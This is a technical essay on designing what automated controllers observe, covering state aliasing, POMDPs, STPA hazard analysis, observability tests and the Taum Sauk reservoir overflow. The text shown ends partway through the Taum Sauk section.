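# Designing what automated controllers observe, and how they misread the systems they run

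## What a controller sees and what it needs to know

An automated controller is a program that runs an installation by reading its instruments and sending it commands. Examples include thermostats and the programs that open reservoir gates, bring generators on line, or add servers to a cloud service when traffic rises. The controller receives an observation, which may consist of sensor readings, computed figures, status flags or text. The installation's state is its actual condition at that moment, in enough detail to determine how it will respond to a command. The observation and the state can differ a great deal, so a decision that follows correctly from the observation may still be disastrous.

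### Once round the loop

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learning program that controlled two cooling plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In such a plant, cold water circulates through the building, absorbs heat and returns warmer. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, moves the heat into a second loop of water, and a cooling tower outside releases it into the air by evaporation.

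The state of such a plant at any moment includes the water temperature in every stretch of pipe, the heat that sun, people and machines are putting into the building, the weather, which chillers are running and how long they have been running, and how much scale and dirt coats the heat exchangers. Sensors measure part of this state. Luo and colleagues had 176 measurements available and gave their program 50 of them, at five-minute intervals. Those 50 readings are the observation. Based on these, the program used its policy, the rule that links what a controller has observed to what it does, to choose an action of 12 numbers. Some switched equipment on or off. The others were setpoints, target values (such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller) that simpler controllers inside the equipment work to reach. The building management system checked the command and could alter it. Then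 the plant responded, its state changed, and new readings arrived.

In symbols, with x for the state, y for the observation and a for the action:

y = h(x),  a = π(y),  x′ = f(x, a, w)

Here π is the policy, f is the physics of the plant, w is whatever the controller does not command, such as the weather, and x′ is the next state. The function h covers everything between the plant and the program, including where the sensors sit, how coarsely they measure, and which readings the designer kept. Real sensors are noisy, so strictly speaking h gives a probability for each reading. Designing what a controller observes means working on h, although most published work on control algorithms focuses on π.

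Luo and colleagues note in a footnote that they call their array of readings the "state", as most applications of reinforcement learning do, and use the two words interchangeably. The readings may not contain everything that determines what happens next, however. Calling them the state does little harm in a paper about algorithms, but in a design review it assumes that the readings are complete, which is what the reviewers need to check.

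### Two states, one reading

Suppose the controller received only the supply water temperature and the on/off status of each chiller. With two chillers running and the water at its target of 42 °F, these readings can be the same whether the building's heat load is 200 tons or 800 (a ton is about 3.5 kW). But data from Luo and colleagues show that in mild weather, at 200 tons, two chillers draw more power than one, while at 800 tons they draw less. The controller should therefore stop a chiller at the low load and leave both running at the high load.

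This is state aliasing, in which two different states x1 and x2 produce the same observation, so h(x1) = h(x2). It becomes dangerous when the states need different actions, because π(h(x1)) = π(h(x2)) for any policy π. The controller must do the same thing in both states, so it will be wrong in at least one. A bigger neural network, a longer training run or a better language model won't help if the controller still works from that one observation. Fixing the problem requires changing h or using earlier readings as well.

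Most aliasing is harmless and even helpful, since a controller that had to distinguish every eddy in the pipes would never learn anything. Some writers therefore reserve the term for the harmful kind. The abstract of *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* applies it to situations that look alike but require different responses, such as when a robot that can see only forward must decide whether to back up, and the right choice depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it.

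The term "perceptual aliasing" goes back to *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991), which used it more broadly, to include cases where one state of the world produces several internal representations, depending on where the agent has directed its attention. The paper showed that aliasing destabilises learning, even in a worked example where the two confused positions called for the same move.

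The confusion can also arise in the software that processes sensor readings. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (Jodogne and Piater, 2007) describes a learner that starts by putting every camera image into a single class, then splits a class when the rewards indicate that its images require different reactions. The camera stays the same throughout, and all the aliasing at the start is in the software. Averaging over many sensors can likewise merge readings that were distinct at the instruments.

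### The partially observable Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has five main parts, starting with the set of states the plant can be in and the set of actions the controller can take. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. Observation probabilities give the chance of each reading in each state. A reward scores the result; for Luo and colleagues, it was the negative of the energy the plant used in five minutes. "Markov" means that the odds of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. If the controller can read the state directly, the model needs no observation probabilities and becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, the model in which most of reinforcement learning was developed.

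Aliasing is then a special case. *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a POMDP whose observation function maps several hidden states to one observation, and notes that this mapping is irreversible. No processing of that single reading can distinguish the states. A sequence of readings and actions sometimes can, because two states that look alike now may have been reached by different routes or may respond differently to the next command. A controller for a POMDP therefore works from its history, often condensed into a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

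*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions, notes that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable needed to choose between safe actions. In a cooling plant, for example, a set of readings might predict the next hour's electricity use very well but contain nothing about whether the standby pump would start. A program trained to save energy would not need that information until the main pump stopped.

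### Rules, learned policies and language models

Controllers differ in where their policy comes from. In most chiller plants, people wrote it as a set of fixed rules, called a sequence of operations. The rules are based on experience and basic physics, and they determine when to start each machine and what setpoint to give it. A reviewer can see which observations each rule uses, but the rules cover only the conditions their authors thought of.

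A learned policy is derived from data, usually by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Luo and colleagues' program trained a group of neural networks to predict energy use and 24 constrained quantities. At each step it scored up to 100,000 candidate actions, discarded those likely to break a constraint, and mostly chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. In three-month live tests at two sites, it used about 9% and 13% less energy than the fixed rules of the equipment maker, Trane. These are good results, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats them as two field experiments rather than a broad rollout. It also does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar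 to Google's.

Other results are less encouraging. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, examine a learned policy on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. In simulation, the shortfall in supply temperature was 0.9 K under the policy and 1.1 K under fixed rules. Over three days on the real network, it was 3.5 K under the policy and 1.1 K under the rules.

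The newest kind of controller is the language-model agent, a large language model that receives the plant's readings as text and acts by calling tools, which are small programs that fetch a time series or write a setpoint. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let such agents adjust a real air-handling plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The agents brought the controlled temperature or humidity into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. A separate safety program refused 25 of their 61 commands. Most studies don't get this close to routine use. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published up to March 2026. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation, and none of the 66 reported sustained operational use.

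Real installations combine different kinds of controller. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers and a learned policy for the other decisions. In Darmstadt, the fixed rules take over whenever a storage temperature leaves its permitted range.

### Four ways to go wrong

When any of these controllers responds wrongly to its input, the fault can lie in four places, and repairing the wrong one won't fix the problem.

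A controller's observations may lack information it needs. The Darmstadt network stores heat in water tanks, each with temperature sensors at the bottom, middle and top. Hot water sits above cold with a sharp boundary between them, so two tanks can show the same three temperatures even though the boundary is at different heights and one tank holds much more heat. Lademann and colleagues conclude that the charge of the storage cannot be determined accurately. Perfect calibration would not fix this, but the controller could use another sensor or an estimate based on the flows in and out of the tank.

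An observation may also be false. In Joo and Kim's plant, the dew-point sensor inside the chamber reads high, and the operators do not use it for judgments. Luo and colleagues found drifting sensors by comparing the temperature of the water leaving a chiller with that of the water in the common supply pipe. The two should be nearly the same when only one chiller is running, but the sensors often disagreed. Taking more readings from a drifting sensor only repeats the error. Somebody has to compare the sensor with an independent measurement, then recalibrate or remove it. Recalibration needs care with a learned policy. The program of Luo and colleagues had learned to compensate for some miscalibration, and a corrected sensor gives readings unlike those the program trained on.

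A reading can also be correct but old. When a measurement was missing from the current five-minute window, the same system filled the gap with an earlier value from within a set look-back period. This hardly matters for outdoor temperature. But water flow can settle at a new setpoint within about five minutes, so a value from ten minutes ago may no longer be correct. The controller needs the age of each reading and a limit on how old a reading can be before it counts as missing. A better sensor would not help, because the old reading was correct when it was taken.

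Finally, a controller may misinterpret an adequate observation. Joo and Kim gave language models the records of a drying unit that had stopped twice outside its schedule, and asked whether it was running as planned. The unit's own automatic control had stopped it, but the stops were easy to mistake for a fault. The records were enough to rule out an outside command, so the models needed an account of how the unit behaves rather than new instruments. Over nine such tasks and four models, adding a written description of the plant to the same plant data raised the share of trials that avoided the most plausible error from 60.5% to 80.2%. Conventional software can also misinterpret observations. Luo and colleagues found sensors reporting in different units from the constants in their constraints, so correct readings were compared with the wrong limits.

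One question separates many of these cases: would a competent engineer, given exactly what the controller received and nothing more, have chosen correctly? If so, the fault is in the interpretation. If not, the reviewer compares each reading with the plant. A reading that never matched is false, and one that matched only at some earlier time is old. If every reading was true and current and the engineer still could not have known, the information was missing. (Commands can also go astray after the decision, which Wang and colleagues treat as a separate stage; no improvement in the observation prevents that.)

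Some cases combine a misread signal with a missing one. Joo and Kim mention a status flag that reports normal operation while the drying unit runs through an abnormal cycle. An operator who takes "normal" to mean "healthy" has misread the flag, but even an operator who knows the difference cannot tell from the flag alone whether the unit is healthy. Operators in this position need both an explanation of the flag and another signal.

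### Why costly plant makes it harder

A controller for large plant can't learn from a million failures the way a program that plays a video game can. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, and five-minute readings gave them only about 300 samples a day. They did have several months of records from the fixed rules, but the rules had repeated many of the same actions, and models trained on those records often ignored the actions altogether. Data on failures is even scarcer, because operators work to prevent them. Joo and Kim based their diagnosis tasks on four real incidents, but the detailed sensor data for two of them no longer existed, so they reconstructed the values from the operators' journal.

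Actions are also hard to reverse. Water released from a reservoir can't be put back. The cooling-plant chillers in Luo and colleagues' study could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, so a controller that stops one because of a misleading reading has to wait to restart it while the building warms up.

When a plant responds slowly, evidence that something is wrong arrives late. The chamber in Joo and Kim's plant warms by at most about 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply-air setpoint, with a time constant of about three hours. If the response is a simple exponential, only 1 − e^(−10/180), or about 5%, of that warming has happened ten minutes after a one-degree change, which is at most about 0.01 °C. At that point, a controller that observes only the current chamber temperature can't distinguish an action that is working from one that never reached the plant. The obvious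 response is to push harder, which is wrong if the action is already working.

The instruments were usually chosen for another purpose, either to let local equipment regulate itself or to give a human operator a display to check against what he could hear and smell on his rounds. Neubauer and colleagues describe buildings that record thousands of points under cryptic, vendor-specific names. These buildings are often decades old and have been refitted several times, with little documentation. Lademann and colleagues call the instrumentation of their research factory extensive and say that industry typically has less. Even in that factory, three thermometers could not show how much heat was in the tank.

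## Find the dangerous states that the observations confuse

Most confusions between states are harmless, but a few can destroy the plant. To find those few, designers have to start with the possible losses and work back to the readings. Going through the list of instruments won't reveal them, because the list contains only what somebody has already thought to measure.

### From losses to critical pairs

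System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that works in this direction. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. Analysts first agree on the losses to prevent, such as injury, wrecked equipment or an interrupted power supply, and on the hazards, which are system-wide conditions that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of what each controller commands and what feedback it receives. For each command, they then list the conditions in which giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or holding it for the wrong length of time would be dangerous. Finally, they work out why a controller might do any of these things. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the same four steps to advanced AI systems and recommends them early in design and for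 systems already in use.

For someone designing observations, the most useful part of the handbook is the process model, the controller's internal representation of the plant, on which it bases its commands. Leveson and Thomas derive the necessary feedback from this model. In their example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid. It must therefore detect skids, which requires the wheel speeds and data from the inertial unit, which measures the aircraft's motion. The controller must also brake automatically after landing, so it needs a signal that the aircraft has landed, such as one from switches that respond to weight on the wheels. Repeating this for every duty gives a list of facts the controller needs, which a reviewer can compare with the readings it will receive.

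In a fixed-rule controller, the process model is a set of variables in the program. Nobody writes out the process model of a learned policy, and Wang and colleagues warn that the policy's internal state may compress or merge information about hazards and be hard to audit.

The handbook traces errors in the process model to missing, false, late or misinterpreted feedback, much the same four faults as in the previous section. A diagram in *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) adds changes over time as another cause. Missing feedback produces state aliasing, and analysts can find what is missing on paper before anyone buys a sensor.

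Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts describe an unsafe command by the true state of the plant, not by what the controller believes. An analyst should write "The controller brakes during a normal take-off" rather than "The controller brakes because it thinks the aircraft has landed", which includes a guess about the cause. Once the true state is recorded, the designer can look for other states that would give the same readings.

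Two accidents in the handbook show what this search is for. The Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors on its legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs deployed, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In 2012 a Tupolev landing in a crosswind in Moscow touched down so softly that its weight-on-wheels switches did not activate. Its thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground and must never deploy in the air, therefore stayed locked. The crew expected them to deploy and raised engine power, which drove the aircraft forward into an embankment. Each controller followed a fixed rule that would have been correct in the state its sensors indicated.

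A critical state is one in which the wrong action, or no action, causes serious loss. The designer lists the critical states and the right action in each, then looks for states that give the same readings, within sensor error, but need a different action. The table below shows this for the two accidents and for two cases from the previous section, the heat storage in Darmstadt and the drying unit with the misleading status flag.

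| Installation and controller | Critical state, and the right action | State that looks the same, and the right action | What both states show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars lander, fixed rules | Legs just deployed, still descending: keep the engines on | Standing on the ground: shut the engines down | Touchdown signal from the legs |
| Airliner, fixed rules | On the runway after a soft landing: release the thrust reversers | Still in the air: keep them locked | No weight on the wheels |
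| Heating network, learned policy | Storage tank nearly empty: add heat | Storage tank well charged: leave it alone | The same three tank temperatures |
| Drying unit, operator or language-model agent | Running through an abnormal cycle: investigate | Healthy: leave it running | Status flag reads "normal" |

A plant with 30 distinct conditions has 435 pairs, but designers usually need to check fewer. They can group the conditions by the action each one needs and check only pairs from different groups.

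Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more. They advocate the method and their handbook gives no figures for these comparisons, so the claim needs independent support. STPA deliberately leaves out likelihood because it is a worst-case analysis, so it can supply the rows of the table but can't rank them.

### When two states may look alike

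State abstraction, the practice of merging states to make a control problem smaller, helps decide which pairs can stay out of the table. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the many existing definitions into one framework, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* uses five of them. The definitions differ in what two states must have in common to be merged. Merging loses nothing if every action has the same long-run value in both states, assuming the best decisions afterwards. A looser rule requires only that the best action be the same.

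For a finished controller the looser rule is usually enough, since confusing two states that call for the same command can't lead it to give the wrong one. But the designer also has to consider later commands. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) uses a maze in which the agent starts on a blue or a red square, walks down a corridor and must turn up or down at the end. The correct turn depends on the colour of the starting square. Both starting squares call for the same first move, but if they looked alike, no controller could reliably choose the correct turn. So a pair belongs in the table if its two states need different actions now, or if they will need different actions later and no new reading will have separated them by then.

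A controller that is still learning also needs to distinguish states that call for the same action but differ in value. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (El Asri and Trischler, 2019) reproduces a maze that McCallum devised in 1996. From the start, the agent can go right to one dead end, with a penalty of 0.5, or left to another, with a penalty of 0.7. At either dead end its best move is to turn right, which gives a reward of 0.7 at the first and 1.0 at the second. Going left is therefore better overall, with a total of 0.3 against 0.2. If the two dead ends look alike, the best policy is still available, because it takes the same action at both. But a learner that gives both dead ends a single average value can distinguish the routes only by their penalties, so it learns to go right.

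El Asri and Trischler then gave the full state of this maze to recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step. They trained two types of network by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Even with the full state, 10 of 50 training runs with the first type and 14 of 50 with the second settled on the worse route. In a failed run they plotted, the network's internal representations of the two dead ends quickly became identical. When they changed the rewards so that the dead ends needed different actions, the failures fell to 4 and 0. Adding an estimate of future reward to the training, or encouraging exploration, removed most of the failures in the first type of network and helped the second less. These mazes are tiny, but they show that a learned controller can confuse states that its observations distinguish.

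### The price of a confusion

Suppose a pump gives identical readings whether it is healthy or about to seize. Of all the occasions on which these readings appear, a share p come from the failing pump. Stopping a healthy pump costs c, and leaving a failing one running costs L, both measured on top of what the right action would have cost. A controller that has only this reading faces two expected losses:

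carry on: pL  stop: (1 − p)c

The controller's lowest possible expected loss is min(pL, (1 − p)c). Stopping is better only when pL > (1 − p)c, or equivalently, when p > c/(c + L).

If a needless stop costs $20,000, a seized pump costs $2 million, and p is 0.005, the threshold for stopping is 20,000/2,020,000, or about 0.0099. Since p is below the threshold, the controller should keep the pump running. It then loses $10,000 per decision on average, compared with $19,900 if it always stopped. No policy restricted to that reading can do better, however long it trains, and choosing at random between the two actions gives an average loss between those two figures. In 1,000 such decisions, the controller will be right about 995 times, so its reported accuracy would look excellent even though it loses $2 million on each of the other five.

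With more than two states or actions, the same reasoning gives the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve, given how probable each state is after the reading.

The $10,000 is also the most that telling the states apart perfectly is worth per decision. If these readings came up on 40 separate occasions a year, a sensor that removed the confusion would be worth up to $400,000 a year. The estimate counts occasions rather than readings because a fault that lasts an hour produces twelve readings, one every five minutes, but perhaps only one chance to save the pump.

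For fixed costs, the unavoidable loss is greatest at the threshold, where it equals cL/(c + L), here about $19,800. It never exceeds c, so a cheaper precaution reduces the loss from a confusion without any new instrument. If slowing the pump protected it as well as stopping it and cost $2,000 when unnecessary, the threshold would fall to about 0.001. The controller should then slow the pump every time, at an expected loss of $1,990.

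The hardest number to estimate is p. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 0.0099, someone must have checked the pump's true condition on about 300 independent occasions and found it healthy every time. The value of p also changes with the policy because, as Allen and colleagues note, the policy affects the mix of hidden states behind an observation. A new controller that runs the pumps harder will bring more of them close to failure, so an estimate of p from the old controller's records may be too low. When the estimate is this weak, it makes sense to calculate the loss over a range of p and see whether the decision changes.

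The formula evaluates one decision at a time. When the same confusion recurs and each action affects what happens next, a policy without memory can do much worse than its first result suggests. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan studied such policies in 1994. In a small example, two states look alike to the controller. Action A earns 1 in the first state and moves the plant to the second, where A loses 1 and changes nothing. Action B does the reverse, earning 1 in the second state and moving the plant back to the first, where B loses 1 and changes nothing. A controller that always chooses A earns 1 at most once and then loses 1 at every step. A controller that tosses a coin breaks even on average. One that knows where it started and remembers its last action earns 1 every time. Random actions are a poor way to run real equipment, but remembering the last action takes little memory. A designer should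 therefore check whether a sequence of readings can distinguish two states before paying for another sensor.

### The rank test

For a plant whose behaviour is close to linear, control theory has a standard test of whether a sequence of readings can reveal the state. Write the plant as

x(t+1) = A x(t),  y(t) = C x(t)

where x is a list of n numbers, A says how they change from one step to the next, and C says which combinations of them the sensors measure. Known commands add a term that the controller can subtract. The designer stacks the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on up to CA^(n−1). If the stack has rank n, meaning that it contains n independent equations, then n successive readings without noise determine the state completely.

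A reservoir can be described by two numbers, the water level in centimetres and the net inflow in centimetres of rise per minute. If the inflow is steady, the level rises by that amount each minute. With a gauge on the level alone, C = [1 0] and CA = [1 1]. These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the reservoir passes. The level readings are enough because subtracting one from the next gives the inflow. With a meter on the inflow alone, C and CA are both [0 1], so the rank is 1 and the level can't be determined from any number of readings.

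A failed test doesn't always mean danger. Two states are permanently indistinguishable only if multiplying the stacked matrix by their difference gives zero, so the designer can check this for each row of the table of critical pairs. With only the inflow meter, a nearly full reservoir and a half-empty one would fail this check, which matters because they need different gate settings.

Passing the test can also mislead, because the test ignores noise and time. Suppose the level gauge has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the controller must tell a steady reservoir from one rising at 0.1 cm a minute. The difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 1.4 cm. The readings must be about 42 minutes apart for the rise to reach three times that. Taking readings every minute and fitting a line through them shortens the wait to about 22 minutes. If the gate has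 to open within 15 minutes, the controller cannot reliably tell the two states apart in time, although the rank is 2. The rank would still be 2 if the inflow affected the level a million times more weakly. The calculation also relies on the model, including its assumption that the inflow stays constant while the controller waits.

### Plants that move between distinct conditions

Much of a plant's behaviour comes in steps, as when valves open or close, pumps start or trip, and servers join or leave a cluster. Engineers model this behaviour as a discrete-event system, a finite set of states with events that move the plant between them. The controller detects only some of these events.

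Such a system is critically observable if, after any sequence of detected events, the controller can say for certain whether the plant is in a critical state. It need not know which state that is. Tong and Ma (2022), in *Verification of k-Step and Definite Critical Observability in Discrete-Event Systems*, trace the idea to work on air traffic management. A program can check it by following sets of possible states:

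1. Start with every state the plant may be in at the outset, including those it can reach without a detected event.
2. For each detectable event, collect all the states that the event could lead to from any member of the set, and add those that the plant could then reach undetected.
3. Repeat step 2 for every new set.
4. When no new sets appear, look for one that contains both a critical and a non-critical state. If there is none, the plant is critically observable.

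Tong and Ma use the example of a warehouse with four zones and a driverless vehicle that unloads in zone 3, the critical state. Sensors detect when the vehicle moves between zones, except from zone 0 to zone 2. It starts in zone 0, so the first set of possible locations is {0, 2}. Event *a* means the vehicle has moved to zone 1, so the set becomes {1}. Event *c* then changes the set to {3}. The controller often can't tell zone 0 from zone 2, but neither is critical. The warehouse passes because no set contains both zone 3 and another zone. If the sensor between zones 1 and 3 were missing, event *a* would give a set containing both, and the warehouse would fail.

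The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of states, but a designer doesn't need all of them. A mixed set exists exactly when two histories with the same detected events can end in one critical and one non-critical state, so a program can follow pairs of states instead. *Critical Observability for Automata and Petri Nets* (Masopust, 2018) shows that this check is efficient for a single automaton, the kind of model used here. For a network of automata, such as one model per pump and valve, it shows that a fast general method is very unlikely to exist, partly because the combined system can be so large. Ten components with four conditions each have over a million joint states and more than 500 billion pairs. For labelled Petri nets, a richer kind of model that can represent unbounded counts, no algorithm can decide the question in general. It becomes decidable if the set of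 critical states is finite or includes all but finitely many states.

Messages also get lost. If the link fails while the vehicle is in zone 1, the vehicle may reach zone 3 without the controller knowing, and no design can prevent that uncertainty while the link is down. Tong and Ma therefore test whether the controller can recover afterward. They number the messages, so a jump from 3 to 6 shows that two are missing. A plant is k-step critically observable if, after losing k messages in a row, the controller can again separate critical from non-critical states once it has received enough further messages. For a plant with n states, checking k = (n² + n)/2 is enough to establish this for losses of any length. For the warehouse, that k is 10. The basic version of their test allows only one outage and no delays, though they say it extends easily to repeated outages.

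All of these checks depend on the model being complete. The Mars lander would have passed them if its model had omitted the fact that deploying the legs can produce the touchdown signal.

### A test on recorded data

Many plants have records but no usable linear model or list of events. For these plants, the designer can take a critical pair and train a classifier, a program that assigns examples to categories, to tell the two states apart using only the observations proposed for the controller. The labels have to come from a source outside those observations, such as an inspection, a repair report or a trusted simulator. If they come from an alarm that is among the observations, the classifier will learn to copy the alarm.

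The split between training and test data matters more than the choice of classifier. Successive readings from one incident are very similar, so all the readings from an incident must go in the same set. The records should also cover similar loads, seasons and operating modes in both states. Otherwise, if the failures all happened in summer, the classifier may succeed by detecting the season instead of the pump's condition.

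The designer then puts the error rates into the cost formula. Suppose that new observations let the classifier detect 90% of failing pumps and raise a false alarm on 2% of healthy ones, with the same costs and p = 0.005 as before. If the controller stops the pump on every alarm, false alarms cost 0.995 × 0.02 × $20,000, or $398 per decision, and missed failures cost 0.005 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $1,000. The expected loss falls from $10,000 to about $1,400. The designer should choose the alarm level with the lowest expected loss, which may be quite different from the level with the highest overall accuracy. A classifier that never raised an alarm would be 99.5% accurate here, but the expected loss would still be $10,000.

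A good result on few incidents is weak evidence. If the classifier misses none of 60 independent failures, the true miss rate could still be nearly 5%. A poor result may only mean that the classifier is too simple or the data too scarce. Repeating the test with every measurement the plant records helps, because the controller may receive only some of them, as in Luo and colleagues' cooling plants. If the full set separates a pair of states that the controller's measurements don't, the designer has left out a useful measurement. If the full set can't separate them either, the plant probably needs a new sensor.

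### How a confusion distorts learned values

A reinforcement learner usually estimates the value of each observation, which is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ. An error in one value can affect decisions at earlier steps, even where the observations are clear.

Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, show this with a variant of the Tiger problem, a standard example in the field. Of two labelled doors, the left one leads to a treasure and the right one to a tiger. The agent can move to the other door or enter. Once inside, it stays there permanently in complete darkness, and it receives a reward of 1 at every step if it is in the treasure room. A perfect policy needs only the label on the door. The two dark rooms look the same, but nothing the agent does there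 matters, so this pair would never belong in a table of critical pairs.

Now let the agent follow a policy of always entering, start in any of the four states with equal probability, and learn by temporal-difference learning. In its simplest form, this method sets the value of an observation to the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next observation. With γ = 0.9, the formulas of Lambrechts and colleagues give these values:

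| Observation | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | 9 | 4.5 |
| Right door | 0 | 4.5 |
| Dark | 5 | 5 |

The value for darkness is correct as an average over the two rooms. But the learner uses it to value both doors, so the treasure and the tiger appear equally good. Lambrechts and colleagues call the gap between the true and learned values the aliasing bias. More training doesn't remove it, because the method converges to 4.5.

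For example, two start-up sequences might bring a turbine to the same steady readings, even though one causes damage that shortens the turbine's life. No command can undo the damage once the turbine is running, so a reviewer might conclude that the observations don't need to distinguish a damaged turbine from an undamaged one. The learner would then assign both sequences the average value of the two conditions, so it would not learn to prefer the harmless sequence.

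The paper also bounds this error. The bound grows with the distance between the belief based on the whole history and the belief based on only what the agent has kept. In the Tiger example, an agent that remembered the left door would be certain of the treasure, while one that retains only "dark" gives it a probability of one half. The error term disappears if the critic, the part of the learner that estimates values, receives the true state during training, which is possible in a simulator. The result holds for simple linear estimates and concerns an upper bound, so it explains why such training can help but doesn't guarantee that it will. Such training also gives the finished controller no new information, so the unavoidable $10,000 in the pump example would remain.

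### Detecting confusion from the learner's own values

The methods described so far need a list of states, a model or labelled records. Allen and colleagues propose a measure, the *lambda discrepancy*, that needs none of these. It is the difference between two estimates of each action's value, made at different settings of a parameter λ. At λ = 0, the estimate comes from the temporal-difference method above, which treats the current observation as if it were the full state. At λ = 1, it comes from Monte Carlo estimation, which averages the rewards that actually followed. Settings in between blend the two methods.

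Allen and colleagues prove that the two estimates always agree in a fully observed problem, where the observation contains everything needed to predict what comes next. Otherwise the estimates may differ. In the Tiger example, Monte Carlo gives the doors their true values of 9 and 0, while the temporal-difference method gives both 4.5. Allen and colleagues also prove that if any policy produces a discrepancy, almost every policy does, so the choice of policy hardly matters for detection. In their maze with the coloured starting squares, the discrepancy grew as they made more of the states look alike.

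Comparing the two methods misses some confusions. In a problem called Parity Check, the agent sees two colours in turn and must then go up if they belong to the same family and down if they don't. The rewards are symmetrical, so every observation has an expected return of zero, and both methods agree on that value under every policy. Adding almost any randomly chosen one-bit memory breaks the symmetry and reveals the problem, so a designer who finds no discrepancy can add a little random memory and measure again.

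The paper also uses the measure in training, penalising a recurrent network for disagreement between its two estimates. It tests this on four simulated tasks: Battleship, a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and two sizes of a problem in which a rover samples rocks. Over 30 runs of each, the network learned faster and finished with better results than the same kind of network without the penalty. On the larger rock problem, the networks without the penalty learned to leave at once for a guaranteed reward of 10 and never improved.

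These examples are games, and the measure is harder to use on an expensive plant. The proofs apply to fully converged values, but a plant that yields a few hundred samples a day may never produce enough data for the values to converge. When the designer estimates the discrepancy from operating data, each observation counts in proportion to how often it occurs, so a rare critical state barely changes the total. If the records contain no failure, neither estimate accounts for failure, and the two can agree perfectly. A discrepancy also doesn't show where the confusion occurs. In the Tiger example, the estimates differ at the two doors, which are clearly labelled, and agree in the dark, where the agent can't tell the states apart.

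## Choose sensors that show the dangerous condition directly

Once designers know which dangerous states the controller can't tell apart, they usually fix the problem with a better measurement. But adding instruments is not enough. The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri had five instruments to prevent one reservoir from being overfilled, and the reservoir overflowed without a warning from any of them.

### The night of 14 December 2005

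The Taum Sauk plant stores electricity by pumping water up to a mountain reservoir when power is cheap and letting it run back down through turbines when demand is high. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled this upper reservoir. Water poured over the wall, washed away the rock embankment underneath and opened a gap about 720 feet (220 metres) wide. The reservoir's roughly 5.4 million cubic metres of water drained in about 25 minutes. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses such plants in the United States, appointed an independent panel to find the cause. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) sets out the panel's findings.

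The automation was conventional. An industrial computer followed fixed rules, stopping one pump when the displayed water level reached 1,592 feet above sea level and the other at 1,594 feet. Operators at a distant plant could also stop the pumps by remote control. Nobody worked at Taum Sauk at night, and the operators had no camera on the reservoir. At 04:39 the computer stopped the first pump. At 05:15 an operator stopped the second, following instructions to stop it just before it reached its automatic limit. Water was already going over the wall, although the display read 1,593.7 feet, more than three feet below the wall's lowest point at about 1,597.0 feet.

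The reservoir had no spillway, a channel that carries surplus water away safely. Paul C. Rizzo Associates' *Forensic Investigation and Root Cause Analysis*, written for the owner, AmerenUE, explains that the design relied on redundant level instruments to keep the pumps from overfilling it. The owner's lawyers hired the engineering company Siemens to examine those instruments. Data in its report (Siemens, 2006) show that the display had also read about 1,593.7 feet on the morning of 11 December, when the reservoir did not overflow. This is state aliasing, because the display gave the same reading for a full reservoir and an overflowing one.

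### How the display came to be wrong

Three pressure sensors hung near the bottom of the reservoir, at about 1,500 feet. Such a sensor measures the weight of the water above it, so the computer could calculate the level as

level = 1,500 ft + depth of water above the sensors

This works only while the sensors stay where they are. If they rise by three feet, the depth above them shrinks by three feet, and so does the displayed level.

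The sensors hung inside a plastic pipe. In 2004 the owner had lined the reservoir with a membrane to stop leaks. To avoid piercing the membrane with bolts, the owner's engineers attached the pipe to two steel cables secured only at the top and bottom of the slope. The flow from the pumps pushed the pipe sideways. Because the sensors hung on fixed lengths of cable from a box on the wall, any bend in the pipe pulled them upwards. After the breach, the owner measured a sideways shift of 14 feet along 119 feet of pipe and calculated that the sensors had risen about 3 feet. The pipe straightened by itself over the following days, so the rise during the breach was probably larger.

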